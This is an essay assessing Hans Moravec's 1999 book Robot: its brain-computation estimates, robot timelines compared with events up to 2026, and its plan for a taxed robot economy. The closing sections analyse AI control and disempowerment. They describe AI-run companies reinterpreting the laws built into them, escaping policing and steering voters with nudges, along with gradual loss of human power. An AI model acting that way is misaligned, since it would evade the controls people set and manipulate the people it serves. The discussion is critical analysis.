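# Hans Moravec's Robot (1999): its forecasts of human-level machines and of humanity's replacement

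## What is Robot, and how did it put a date on human-level machines?

*Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* is a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The book predicts that machines will match human intelligence in less than fifty years, suggests how people might live comfortably in a fully automated economy, and closes with two chapters of speculation about intelligence in the far future. Moravec expects machines to displace humanity eventually. This troubles him less than it troubles many others, because he regards the machines as our descendants, "mind children" built in our likeness.

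*Robot* grew out of a disagreement at Stanford in the 1970s, which Moravec describes in his *Preface* (1998). He was finishing a thesis there on a mobile robot that could see. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, believed that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent, but Moravec's work on vision persuaded him that they were too slow. A picture from a robot's camera contains about a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to touch every point once, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. Moravec argued this in a magazine article in 1978 and at length in *Mind Children* (1988), which *Robot* updates and extends.

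Moravec's forecast has three parts. In *Power and Presence*, the preview of the book's third chapter, Moravec (1998) argues that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. He then estimates the brain's power in the same units as a computer's, and extrapolates the falling price of computing to the year when that much power will be cheap. An error in the first part matters far more than an error in the second. Because computing gets cheaper exponentially, a tenfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by only the years needed for three or four doublings of computing power per dollar. But if something other than computing power holds AI back, the method gives no date.

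### The brain's power, measured from the eye

Moravec's unit is the MIPS, a million computer instructions per second. To convert nerve tissue into MIPS he chose the retina, the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it well and because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives it a million output fibres, each reporting edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

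- 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS for the retina.
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, his figure for how much larger the brain is than the retina = 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The figure of 100,000 does not follow from Moravec's own measurements. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. To reach 100,000, the retina would have to cover only about a third of a square centimetre. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) gave the retina's width as two centimetres, but counted only the tenth of a millimetre of its thickness that holds the image-processing circuits, and put nerve tissue at about 50,000 MIPS per gram. On that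 reckoning, the working part of the retina weighs 0.02 grams and a 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy. These differences have little effect on the date, because the gap between 30,000 and 100,000 is fewer than two doublings of computer power.

A more serious doubt is whether a gram of cortex does as much useful computing as a gram of retina. Moravec had no way to check this, and in the 2000 article he called the step "a risky extrapolation". He also assumed very efficient programming. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a cell that can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating the individual cells.

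He checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper that covers much of the same ground as the chapter, Moravec (1998) found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a brain of 10 billion MIPS would fit the same result with an efficiency of about one three-thousandth.

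### From power to a date

Moravec argues that computing power sets the pace of AI, so he has to explain why AI achieved so little between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. He says AI researchers never got the benefit. Defence money after Sputnik gave them $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, but they had to manage with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The shrinking budget per machine cancelled out the whole improvement, and AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which by his scale is the power of an insect.

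Around 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling and its power began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs gained new abilities as computing power increased. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10, and a road at 100. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec uses computer chess as a kind of comparison group. Companies lent their largest machines to computer chess for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving through the decades when most of AI stood still.

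Increasing computing power from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings, a factor of 200,000. Moravec's data on 150 computers showed the doubling time for a given price shrinking from two years in the postwar decades to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1998, doubling every 12 months reaches the target around 2016, every 18 months around 2024, and every 24 months around 2033. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030, which did not require the pace of the 1990s to continue. His target price was about $1,000, because he reasoned that a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human. In his schedule, humanlike robots arrive roughly a decade after the hardware, at the end of four generations of machines.

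Moravec had forecast a date for human-level machines before *Robot*. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that human vision does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on whole million-point images every second. The standard research computer of the day needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the requirement tenfold, because a flexible computer need not apply every operation everywhere, and concluded that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces how his figures changed afterwards.

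| When | Power of the brain | How he estimated it | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 million MIPS | Switching operations in the brain, compared with computer circuits | A million linked microprocessors, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| End of the 1970s | 1 million MIPS | The same | A supercomputer, in about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
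| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10 million MIPS | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998, *Robot* | 100 million MIPS | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The early dates slipped mainly because Moravec stopped expecting anyone to pay for a crash programme and decided to wait for prices to fall. Between 1988 and 1998 he made his target ten times harder and the price he allowed ten times lower, but the date barely moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed. Moravec concedes in the preface that his new schedule is probably too optimistic for the first years and too pessimistic for the later ones.

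### The objections of 1998

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Moravec's paper, comments on it, and his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged the premise. He observed that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because progress in these fields looked limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems where progress seemed limited by how much a program knew about the world. If they were right, success in the fields Moravec listed gives no reason to expect that faster hardware will bring success in the others.

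Moravec replied that McCarthy and other pioneers had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. Most human cleverness is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the accumulation of knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply the experience.

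Hanson also asked why, if computing power per researcher is what counts, most of the researchers shouldn't be dismissed and their salaries spent on computers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model, which assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each would succeed in year 20. With 125 researchers and eight times as much computing each, the power would be available in year 17. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, since many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

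That answer makes trial and error a second requirement alongside computing power, but the model contains no equation for it. Hanson pointed out this omission and said that nobody could derive the best research plan without knowing how many trials the job takes, what each one costs and how the number grows with staff. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the sensible course would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

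Anders Sandberg, in the same commentary, questioned Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought neuron count a better guide than volume, and put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 100 million neurons. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies that it was too large. Moravec had multiplied the retina's computing power by 100,000, so the smaller ratio lowers the answer to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec did not mention the slip and defended the use of volume instead. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computing out of each unit of tissue, whatever the cell count.

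Sandberg's other estimate is higher. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of 100 neurons, each column linked to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 pulses a second and one instruction per pulse, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. Moravec objected that this measures switching activity rather than results. Even if Sandberg is right, the hundredfold increase would delay the forecast by only about ten years, because it requires 6.6 more doublings at 18 months each.

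The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch was surprised by so much emphasis on speed. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that not much came of it. He argued that representing complex knowledge, common sense, time and space were problems of structure, for which speed was only one necessary condition. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, whereas he estimated that AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of 100 million. This is a good reason to think that the early programs could not have worked on the machines they had, but it doesn't answer Duch's point, because a sufficiently powerful computer could still lack the necessary structure.

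### The estimate after twenty-five years

The most thorough later study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with fractional parts. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible based on how neurons and synapses work, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. Moravec's 10^14 and Sandberg's 10^16 both fall within that range. But Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain. Moravec's number has therefore held up better than his reasoning. The experts are still far from agreement, with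 Carlsmith's range spanning a factor of 10,000.

The price forecast has done well too. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, an AI processor, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, so $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, a tenth of what Moravec forecast for 2030. In 1998, $1,000 bought 500 MIPS. If we ignore the difference in units, computing per dollar doubled about every 18 months between then and 2020. At that rate, the last factor of ten would take until about 2025. To meet his deadline of 2030, prices need only halve every three years.

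The units differ greatly, however. Moravec took his MIPS from benchmark suites, sets of varied test programs that exercise memory as well as arithmetic. The advertised speed of an AI chip is the peak rate of circuits that multiply tables of numbers, often of 16 bits or fewer, and no ordinary program comes near it. Moravec had run into this gap himself in 1992, when he tried to run his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, and his desktop computer already gave him 20. Peak speed is a fairer guide for neural networks, which consist mostly of such multiplications, than for the hand-written vision programs behind the retina estimate.

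Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He thought a balanced machine should have about a megabyte of memory per MIPS. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than his figure for the brain, so by his standard a chip can match the brain's speed and still have far too little memory.

Another objection is that hardware does not supply the software. Carlsmith notes that Moravec recognised this difficulty. Carlsmith's version, which suits present-day AI, is that hardware able to run a system is not enough, because somebody must also train the system. He cites an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. At Moravec's rate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities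 for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10^26 operations. A training run close to that ceiling would use about a thousand times as many operations as a brain performs in its first 30 years.

Training also bears on Hanson's question about knowledge. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make, so more computing power can partly make up for a field's lack of knowledge. This supports Moravec's hunch, though not his strict claim about pace. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

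Moravec foresaw that training would be separated from use. Animals learn individually, he wrote, but a robot can receive a copy of what another machine has learned. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to work through the training data and pass the results to vast numbers of cheaper machines. He underestimated how much computation training would take. A factory computer with 1,000 times the power of a human-level robot would perform 10^17 operations a second, and would need about 30 years for a training run of 10^26 operations.

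He also missed how copying changes the economics. The owner of a machine that trains a mind can spread the cost over every copy of that mind, and so has a reason to buy the computing long before its price falls to $1,000. In the paper, Moravec had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one imitation human when millions of inexpensive originals were available. When David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, asked why nobody should spend tens of millions of dollars on human-level AI straight away, Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay.

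## What did the book predict for robots, and what has happened?

Moravec expected companies to work up to a humanlike robot by selling a series of simpler machines, each with the brainpower of a more advanced animal than the last, and to develop each kind with the earnings from the one before. The series leads to the universal robot, a mass-produced machine that can run a program for almost any physical task, as a computer can for any information task. In the book's preface, Moravec predicted the first universal robots by 2010 and four generations of them, each spanning a decade. *Rise of the Robots*, his *Scientific American* article of December 1999, gave each generation a level of computing power.

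| Generation | Expected by | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Spatial sense |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Adaptability |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Imagination |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

The article gives dates only for the first and fourth generations, and the other two follow from the preface's ten-year steps. To go from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years, computing power has to double every 2.1 years, which is slower than any pace Moravec had recorded since the war.

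### How each generation would work

In *The Age of Robots*, an earlier article with lower figures for computing power, Moravec (1993) imagined a robot working in a kitchen. The robot cannot complete a key step because part of the workspace is awkwardly small. He followed this example only through the first two generations of robots, but his descriptions of later generations show how they would handle the same problem.

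A first-generation robot runs a fixed program, and Moravec thought most such robots would have "the personality of a washing machine". The program contains modules for recognising, grasping and moving particular items, which large computers at the factory have learned in advance. If the programmers did not foresee a cramped corner of the kitchen, for example, the robot fails there every time. The owner can then abandon the task, rearrange the room or get new software.

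In the second generation, the program offers alternatives for each step, such as gripping a handle from above or from below. Separate "conditioning modules" produce a reward signal when the robot works fast or keeps its batteries charged, and a penalty when it hits or breaks something. Alternatives that earn rewards become more likely. In the cramped corner, the robot makes several false starts, then settles on a movement that fits. Moravec expected these modules to interact in ways too complex to predict, so the factory would test them first in a simulator. The simulator would use data from working robots, such as how likely a given grip is to lift a given object.

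The third generation carries the simulator on board. The robot recognises each object in the kitchen and links it to a model of how that object behaves. It can then rehearse the awkward step many times in simulation, with the conditioning modules switched on, and will probably succeed on its first physical attempt. By running the simulation slightly ahead of real time, it can also catch a mistake before making it. The simulator also models people, so if someone asked why there are candles on the table, the robot could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners.

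Fourth-generation robots add a program that reasons about what is in the simulator. Given only the goal of making dinner, such a robot could write its own plan and avoid the cramped corner. Moravec's model was Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959. Before it tried to prove that two triangles were congruent, the program constructed an example with random numbers and measured the triangles. If they did not match, it abandoned that line of proof. A robot could likewise discard a plan that failed in simulation.

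### Why he put them in that order

Moravec took the order from the evolution of vertebrates. In an article of December 2000, he argued that this route needs no great theory, because natural intelligence evolved in small steps and the animal at each step could survive. He also compared the largest nervous systems of each period with the memory of large computers. The earliest vertebrates, about 470 million years ago, had perhaps 100,000 neurons, and computers had 100,000 bits of memory by 1955. Small mammals with several hundred million neurons appeared about 220 million years ago, and 100 million bits was common by 1985. On these figures, engineering took 30 years to make an advance that took evolution 250 million years. Moravec estimated that engineering was about ten million times faster over the whole record.

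The comparison of size shows that computers grew quickly, but it is no reason to expect machines to gain abilities in the same order as animals did.

The preface also gives a different timetable from the one in the table. Moravec says there that our ancestors took 300 million years to go from insect to lizard complexity, then 150 million to reach the mouse, 70 million to reach the monkey and 50 million to reach the human. At ten million times the speed, those steps take 30, 15, 7 and 5 years. Counting from 1998, the lizard-like robot would arrive in 2028 and the humanlike one in 2055. Moravec kept his equal ten-year steps, and this mismatch is why he warned that the timescale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

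### The dated claims

The book's earliest forecast was for factory vehicles that could work in unmapped areas by about 2000. Most driverless vehicles of the time followed wires buried in the floor, and the more advanced ones needed an expert to program each route. Customers also wanted six months without trouble, so they rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got lost or fell down stairs. Moravec planned to supply the missing navigation himself, but it took longer than he hoped. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) reported that he and Scott Friedman had founded a company called Seegrid that February. Its first product, a cart that could learn its way around a building after being pushed through it once, was still about a year away.

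The machine Moravec predicted did work, but it arrived at least four years later than he forecast. According to Fortune (2015), Seegrid was using its vision technology to move materials in factories by 2015. Seegrid (2026) reports that its vehicles have driven themselves a total of 20 million miles in customers' factories and warehouses.

Moravec predicted home vacuum robots by 2005, and by October 2003 customers were buying iRobot's $200 Roomba. But the Roomba was simpler than the robot he had in mind. *Universal Robots* (Moravec, 1998), the preview of the book's fourth chapter, describes a "Dustbot" with twelve small cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer. It would measure the distance to several thousand points about once a second, map the home in three dimensions and empty itself at a docking station. The first Roombas had no map and cleaned by wandering about and bumping into things. They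 sold anyway, before Seegrid had a product, so the home market did not have to wait for factories to pay for better navigation.

Moravec expected success with vacuuming to lead to cleaning robots with arms, then to larger household robots, and eventually to the universal robot. The mass market arrived, but this progression did not follow. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion and describes their abilities as limited and narrow.

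The book predicted universal robots by 2010, but they did not arrive. Moravec had already moved the date to 2020 in his slides for *Robots*, a talk he gave in October 2000. His 2003 article also gave 2020, and put the three later generations about 30, 40 and 50 years away. Universal robots had not arrived by 2020 either.

What robots can do unaided in 2026 depends heavily on how much people can arrange the surroundings for them. As of February, Rivière and Denain found navigation in commercial use for food delivery, warehouse transport and inspection, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. Warehouse picking was the main exception. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it stays in one place, in an area without people. No robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad,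 or the whole job of closing a rubbish bag and carrying it out. Moravec had listed taking out the garbage among the simple chores for 2010.

The most informative trial in homes came in September 2026. The company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had trained on these three tasks, but never in these homes or with these objects. According to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房* (2026), an attempt succeeded only if the robot completed the whole task without a human intervening for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If failures were independent and equally common in all three tasks, a robot with that record would finish all three in fewer than one home in five. Figure ran the trial itself, but the rules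 were stricter than those of an ordinary demonstration.

Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, is optimistic about such results. Adcock (2026) called work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" and posted four hours of video from the homes. *π0.5* (2025), from the rival company Physical Intelligence, was more guarded. It acknowledged that robots could perform acrobatics and fold laundry, but said that the biggest challenge was to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. The two companies agree on the problem. A success rate of 56 per cent is real progress, but an owner would still have to check every bed.

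Customers who order NEO, the $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, are in effect paying for human help too. The robot comes with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Salvador's best factory example is a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. A Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. The work was useful, but the robot did one job in one place, behind extra safety barriers. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a larger, four-year rollout in warehouses that still depends on successful trials. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by HumanoidMegaHub, counted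 more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, but attributed most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Factories, by comparison, installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, and most industrial robots repeat a scripted routine.

The mouse-like generation, due by 2020, did not arrive either. Nobody was selling a general-purpose robot that year, let alone one that gradually adapted to its owner's kitchen. Even in Figure's trial, the robots used one fixed version of the model for each task, without adjusting it to the home.

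A shortage of computing power does not explain these failures. By 2020 a $10,000 chip had the peak speed that Moravec assigned to a human brain. Even if a robot could use only a thousandth of that speed, it would have 100,000 MIPS, his figure for a mouse. Moravec said in the 1999 article that it would count against him if some skills eluded robots even after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Housework in 2026 looks rather like such a skill, but robots may lack experience rather than some principle that brains have and computers don't. Figure also tested a version of its model that had the same design and the same training on the three tasks, but had not first learned from a large collection of human behaviour. Its success rate was 9 per cent.

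The dates for the third and fourth generations, 2030 and 2040, have not arrived, so those two predictions remain open.

### Reasoning came before housework

Moravec is best known for what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning, which humans find hard, is easier for machines than perception and movement, which humans find easy. He told IT World Canada that it is "much harder for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems". In the 1993 article he recalled that when laboratories first connected their programs to cameras and mechanical arms in the early 1970s, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, while programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen. He explained the difference by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and we overlook these skills because everybody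 has them. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and our brains are not well organised for it.

In the 1998 paper on computer hardware, Moravec illustrated the paradox with a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Growing computer power is like water flooding this landscape from the bottom. By his account, the water covered the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998, and at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

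In 2026 AI is overtaking people at theorem proving, which Moravec placed in the foothills of his landscape of human abilities. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) describes the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture was a central open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

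Office work is following. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The robots' 56 per cent is higher, but the standard is much lower, since almost any adult can do tasks such as folding a towel.

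Moravec's picture of the flood was broadly right about this order, but not in every detail. He placed social interaction among the highest peaks, yet AI systems could hold a fluent conversation before any robot could be trusted to tidy a room. Physical skills also varied in difficulty. Robots learned to walk, and even to do acrobatics, before they could handle unfamiliar objects reliably.

The four generations fit events much less well, because they put general reasoning last. Moravec put it there because he thought the symbols in a reasoning program meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A program for medical diagnosis, for example, needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. A third-generation robot's simulator would connect such symbols to real things, and the fourth generation would use the simulator to reason. But he expected the ordinary AI industry to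 keep improving its reasoning programs in the meantime. In 1993 he suggested that these programs would borrow the robots' simulators and so become grounded in the physical world.

General reasoning arrived without help from universal robots, since none existed. Robotics now borrows more from general AI than general AI borrows from robotics. Rivière and Denain report that several leading robotics companies start from models already trained on images and text, and expect general language models to take over more of a robot's planning. Figure built its previous system this way, on a vision and language model, but trained the one in the home trial from scratch on human behaviour.

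Moravec's warning about his timescale therefore holds in both directions. His forecast was too early for robots that do simple chores and too late for machines that can abstract and generalise, which he did not expect until about 2040.

Several of the mechanisms Moravec described are now in use, although they did not arrive one generation at a time. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for the robot's whole body that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Figure then transferred it directly to real robots across its fleet. This is close to Moravec's plan for training robots at the factory. He also predicted that third-generation robots would imagine an action before taking it, and 1X does something similar by deriving its robots' actions from a model that first learned to generate video.

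## How would people live once robots did all the work, and should they then give way?

Moravec told the writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism* (1995), that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. The fifth chapter of *Robot* suggests how people might live after that, in what Moravec called the Age of Robots. His 1993 article of that name set out the economics most fully, and the book keeps its main idea that robots do the work, governments tax the robot companies, and everybody lives on the proceeds.

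### From wages to a pension at birth

In the 1993 article, Moravec began with the industrial revolution, which destroyed cottage industries and enriched factory owners until political reform and shorter working hours spread the gains. He did not expect shorter hours to work again, because once robots could do almost everything, the working day would have to fall nearly to zero to keep everyone employed.

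Moravec doubted that people could instead earn a living by amusing one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing. A musician can buy food today because some of the audience work in farms and factories and spend their wages on concerts. When robots replace those workers, the wages stop, and the robots do not spend money on concerts. Money accumulates in the automated industries. Prices fall, but so do the incomes of everyone outside those industries, and in the extreme case robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

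Shareholders would still have an income after robots replaced workers, because they collect dividends until they sell their shares. Ownership would then be the only source of income from industry. Everyone else would live by serving the owners, much as feudal townspeople sold their goods to landowning lords. Moravec thought a democratic majority would not tolerate this for long and would vote to change the system.

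He proposed using Social Security, the American state pension, which already transfers income from workers to retired people. Taxes on robot companies could pay a growing part of the cost, and the government could gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He wanted to keep the word "pension" because it described "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested the alternative of giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Shares are harder to take away than a pension, which lasts only as long as voters and governments support it. But people can sell shares. Moravec remarked that those who squandered theirs could work for others, though that option would be of little help if robots did every job better.

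Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put labour's share of US output at around 60 per cent, stable for over a century, so wages still return money to consumers. If robots took over all work and output stayed the same, the government would have to collect 60 per cent of output in tax to replace the lost wages. If output grew tenfold, 6 per cent of the larger output would be enough. The plan therefore depends more on enormous growth than on high tax rates.

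Moravec was confident that people would enjoy the leisure. *Progress in Robotics*, a review by Case (2000) in *SIAM News*, reports his argument that Stone Age villagers typically worked two to four hours a day, so evolution has prepared us for an easy life. He also compared the future to the oil-rich Gulf states, where foreign workers already do the work that robots would do, while citizens enjoy free education, health care and undemanding government jobs. In Moravec's view, most of those citizens seem content, and the main threat to them comes from poorer neighbours.

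A country without robot companies would also have trouble funding the pension, since it would have nothing to tax. In 1993 Moravec hoped that poor countries would attract such companies with raw materials and low taxes, because a trained workforce would no longer matter. Case expected the opposite. Cheap labour is the only advantage most poor countries seem to have, and once robots make it worthless, factories can move next to their customers.

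Case also disputed the order in which people would lose their jobs. Moravec pictured the world's workers as a triangle, with many low-skilled jobs at the base and a few elite jobs at the top. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upwards until they left through the top. Case objected that automation was removing jobs from the middle, as computers and machine tools replaced middle managers and skilled production workers. The remaining jobs were either too complex for a machine or not worth building one for. He agreed that most people would eventually be unemployable, but thought they would leave the triangle at both ends.

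Moravec's own landscape of human competence supports Case here. If hand-eye coordination is among the last skills machines acquire, cleaners will probably keep their jobs longer than bookkeepers. That difference could also delay the vote for a universal pension, because people still in work might object to paying for those who are not.

Rob Kling, who organised a symposium on intelligent machines in 1999, complained more broadly that Moravec and other authors were "extremely good at circumventing the industrial and economic ramifications of their predictions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999). He pointed out that companies build machines, and that companies wanted them for narrow tasks. This is hard on Moravec, who thought a good deal about the economics, and companies now sell general-purpose AI. But Kling was right to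 ask about the companies, because the pension Moravec proposed for humans depends on controlling them.

### Laws for robot companies

*Robot* describes the main human job of the 21st century as "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries", in a passage Bill Joy quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec calls machines that remain under human law "tame". The 1993 article explains how he hoped to keep them that way.

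Robots would have no vote. Moravec expected few qualms about this, because enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, whereas engineers can build a robot that enjoys its role. Robot companies could own property and make contracts, as companies do now, but they would have no right to life, and competition or the courts could kill them.

The most important control would be inside the machines. Moravec thought a company's controlling mind might resemble that of a fourth-generation robot, with powerful reasoning and simulation modules to make plans and much simpler conditioning modules to judge outcomes. He wanted to put all of corporate law into the conditioning modules, including human rights and antitrust rules, with weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, "police clauses" would make the lawful companies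 cut off its services or use force against it. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and force any company that grew too large to split up.

This was an early plan for what researchers now call alignment, making AI systems pursue what people want. Moravec's own writing shows where the plan could fail.

Moravec expected small communities, or "tribes", to levy more and more of the taxes, and he conceded that a tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away. He thought such tribes would learn to expect less. But companies that need no trained workers can settle almost anywhere, so each tribe has a reason to tax less than the others, and he proposed no minimum tax rate.

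A deeper problem is that the companies would be funding their own customers. Moravec wrote that tax would be a company's biggest expense and that its income would come mostly from human customers. If those customers live on pensions and dividends, they are spending money that the companies paid out. One company can profit by taking customers from another, but the companies as a group are giving away everything that people consume. They would do better to trade only with one another, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the law can enforce it.

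The law itself may fail. Moravec admitted that companies might "find creative interpretations of the laws", and he allowed for a period of tuning. Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair the damage when robots broke the first, and that the system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Police clauses might stop one rogue company among many sound ones. But if every company has the same law built in, the companies that act as police have the same loopholes as the rest.

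The voters are the weakest point of Moravec's plan. He expected companies to win customers by studying human psychology in ever greater detail and steering people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and write their laws. Moravec wanted to limit the dangerous powers that companies could sell to people, but he suggested no limit on persuasion.

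### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues turn worries like these into a general argument. Societies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does all this work, a government can neglect its citizens with few consequences for itself, even if they still vote. This can happen without any machine rebelling, because companies and states that insist on keeping humans in charge lose out to those that don't.

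Moravec used states that live on oil revenue as his model for a happy retirement, but Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a warning. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and it can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Moravec was looking at how well the citizens live and Kulveit and colleagues at how much power they have. But power matters more to people who would have no other income if the payments stopped.

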